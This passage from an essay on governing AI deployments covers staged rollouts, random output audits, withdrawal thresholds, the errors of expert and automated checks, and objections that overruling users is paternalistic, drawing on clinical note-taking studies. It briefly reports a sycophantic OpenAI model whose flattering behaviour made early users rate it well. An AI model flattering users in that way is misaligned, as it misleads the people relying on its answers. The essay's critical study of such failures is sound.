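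Konrad and colleagues argue for their conditions but don't test whether deployments that meet them fail less often. Their yes-or-no scoring also leaves evaluators to decide what counts as adequate monitoring. An operator could satisfy several conditions on paper with an appeals address that nobody reads or a withdrawal plan that nobody has rehearsed. Their suggested measures make this harder because they include how quickly appeals are answered, how they end, and how long it takes to act after a limit is exceeded.

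A staged release limits the harm from faults that the test missed. Suppose a system handles 100,000 requests a day, a new fault affects 1% of them, and the operator needs three days to find the fault and restore the old version. The fault would affect 3,000 requests in a full release, but about 30 in a release to 1% of users.

The smaller release will draw fewer complaints, but it needn't slow detection if the operator checks a fixed number of outputs. An audit of 200 outputs a day has an 87% chance of including at least one faulty output on the first day, whether the system handles 1,000 requests or 100,000. The auditors must still recognise the fault.

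The operator should choose the first users at random, because volunteers may be unusually enthusiastic or skilled. Each stage must also measure something other than approval. OpenAI first released its sycophantic model to a small group, but those users' reactions made the model look good.

Staging delays improvements for everyone else and means running two versions at once. A team under pressure could also rush through the stages before it has enough evidence. To prevent this, the plan can require a minimum number of audited outputs at each stage rather than a minimum number of days.

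### Audits and withdrawal

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes one way to audit a system during a pilot. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI tool that listens to consultations and drafts notes. They produced 7,545 notes with it and assessed 356 of them (4.7%) for omissions, invented statements, wrongly included material and bias. They rated each error by how much harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

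A severity rating is more useful than an overall satisfaction rating, because one invented allergy may matter more than 50 clumsy sentences. A physician who was at the consultation may notice missing information that an outsider reading the note would not. But physicians who assess notes they have already used may miss the same errors again. A second reviewer who works from a recording can measure how often this happens. Someone other than the users should draw the sample at random, since users may prefer to assess short or memorable cases.

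The pilot also recorded how much of each note the physicians edited. Measuring edits takes less work than an audit, but it has the same weakness as a confidence gate, since a physician may leave a note unedited because it is perfect or because they did not read it closely.

Audits can find serious problems in products that customers have already accepted. Fox and colleagues describe a related study that tested three commercial note-taking products on the same 142 consultations. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

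Audit results matter only if they can lead to withdrawal. Suppose an operator accepts an error rate of 5% and audits 100 random outputs each week. If it withdraws the system whenever it finds 11 or more errors, it will probably catch a rise to 15% within a week or two. But it also has about a 45% chance of withdrawing an unchanged system during a year, because any of the 52 audits could find that many errors by chance. Raising the threshold to 13 errors cuts that risk to about 7%. The audit would then catch a rise to 15% about three weeks in four, but a rise to 10% only one week in five.

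An operator can reduce this conflict by auditing more outputs or by responding in steps. It might pause the rollout and run a larger audit at 11 errors, then restore the previous version at 13. A single error that could kill someone might justify immediate withdrawal, whatever the weekly count. The operator should also decide who can order the withdrawal at night or on a holiday.

Some researchers have tried to trigger warnings from the gap between how much a user trusts a system and how much trust it deserves. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates both during a conversation. Over 15 sessions, stricter limits for riskier situations did not make the warnings respond to risk as intended. The estimate of the system's trustworthiness also started from a general test score instead of evidence about the task. The researchers attribute both problems to reducing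 trust and trustworthiness to single numbers and acting on the difference. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six observed cases of excessive trust. This is encouraging, but six cases are far too few to rely on. For now, counted errors are a sounder basis for withdrawing a system than an estimated trust gap.

Withdrawing a system also harms people who have built their work around it, and some users will resist, as GPT-4o's users did. Keeping the previous version ready reduces the disruption. It also makes managers more likely to withdraw a faulty system, because they have a working one to replace it with.

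### When experts and tests are wrong too

One objection to overruling users is that the people and tests that overrule them also make mistakes. Fox and colleagues used language models to compare 98 clinician-written reference notes, which researchers often treat as the right answers, with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The standard was strict, since a good note may leave out minor facts, but an evaluation that treated these notes as perfect would penalise some systems for being right.

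Automated checks had a different weakness: they often missed omissions. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of notes, one complete and one with an error, and measured how often the judges scored the flawed note lower. The eight designs they tested did so 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where 50% is chance. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so a panel of users might catch what the automated test misses.

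These results support using seeded errors to measure every check, including expert review, but they don't support going back to approval alone. Several imperfect checks can work well together if they miss different errors. Three checks that each miss 30% of errors will together miss only 2.7% if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they all miss the same errors. In Litvak's test, the best AI system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together found 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, though, and combining many checks can produce so many that the real errors are hard to find.

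Omissions may need a different procedure. Fox and colleagues had a model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, which detected omissions better than asking whether anything was missing. One version flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of complete notes, so it still missed most of the notes with omissions.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that in legal work, reviewing a document can never show what is missing from it, and that a lawyer can find a missed precedent only by redoing the research. Listing the facts independently redoes part of the work, which may be why it helps. The paper also argues that a judgement about one generated document doesn't carry over to others. An audit can estimate how often a system fails and so help decide whether to deploy it, but a lawyer still has to check each document that goes to court.

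### When overruling users is paternalistic

Another objection is that adults should be free to choose a system they like, even if experts consider it inferior. People know their own purposes best, and reliability isn't all they want. Someone who uses a chatbot to invent stories may reasonably prefer a charming system that gets facts wrong.

This objection is strongest when users know the error rate and bear the consequences themselves. Lijo suggests a figure to help them decide. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if the average error wastes less than 600 minutes (18/0.03). A student making practice notes might accept that tradeoff, while an accountant preparing a company's tax return might not. Publishing the time saved and the extra errors would let each of them choose without anyone setting a single standard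 for both.

The objection is weaker when users approve because they wrongly believe that the answers are correct. The gate then corrects a factual mistake rather than overriding a preference. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, a gate that used the later ratings would have followed the shoppers' informed judgement more closely than one that used the first ratings.

Freedom of choice is also a weak argument for deploying a system when other people bear the consequences of its errors. A doctor may enjoy using a system that endangers patients, and a manager may approve one whose mistakes the staff have to fix. The people affected should have some influence on the decision, for example through the right to appeal that Konrad and colleagues propose.

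A strict gate can do harm by keeping out a useful system. A translation tool that is right 90% of the time might fail a 95% minimum, even if its users would otherwise have no translation. The organisation should therefore compare a system with what people would use instead, and consider allowing it for a narrower task before refusing it altogether. The tool might be allowed for reading menus, with a clear warning about its error rate, while a hospital kept using an interpreter for consent forms.
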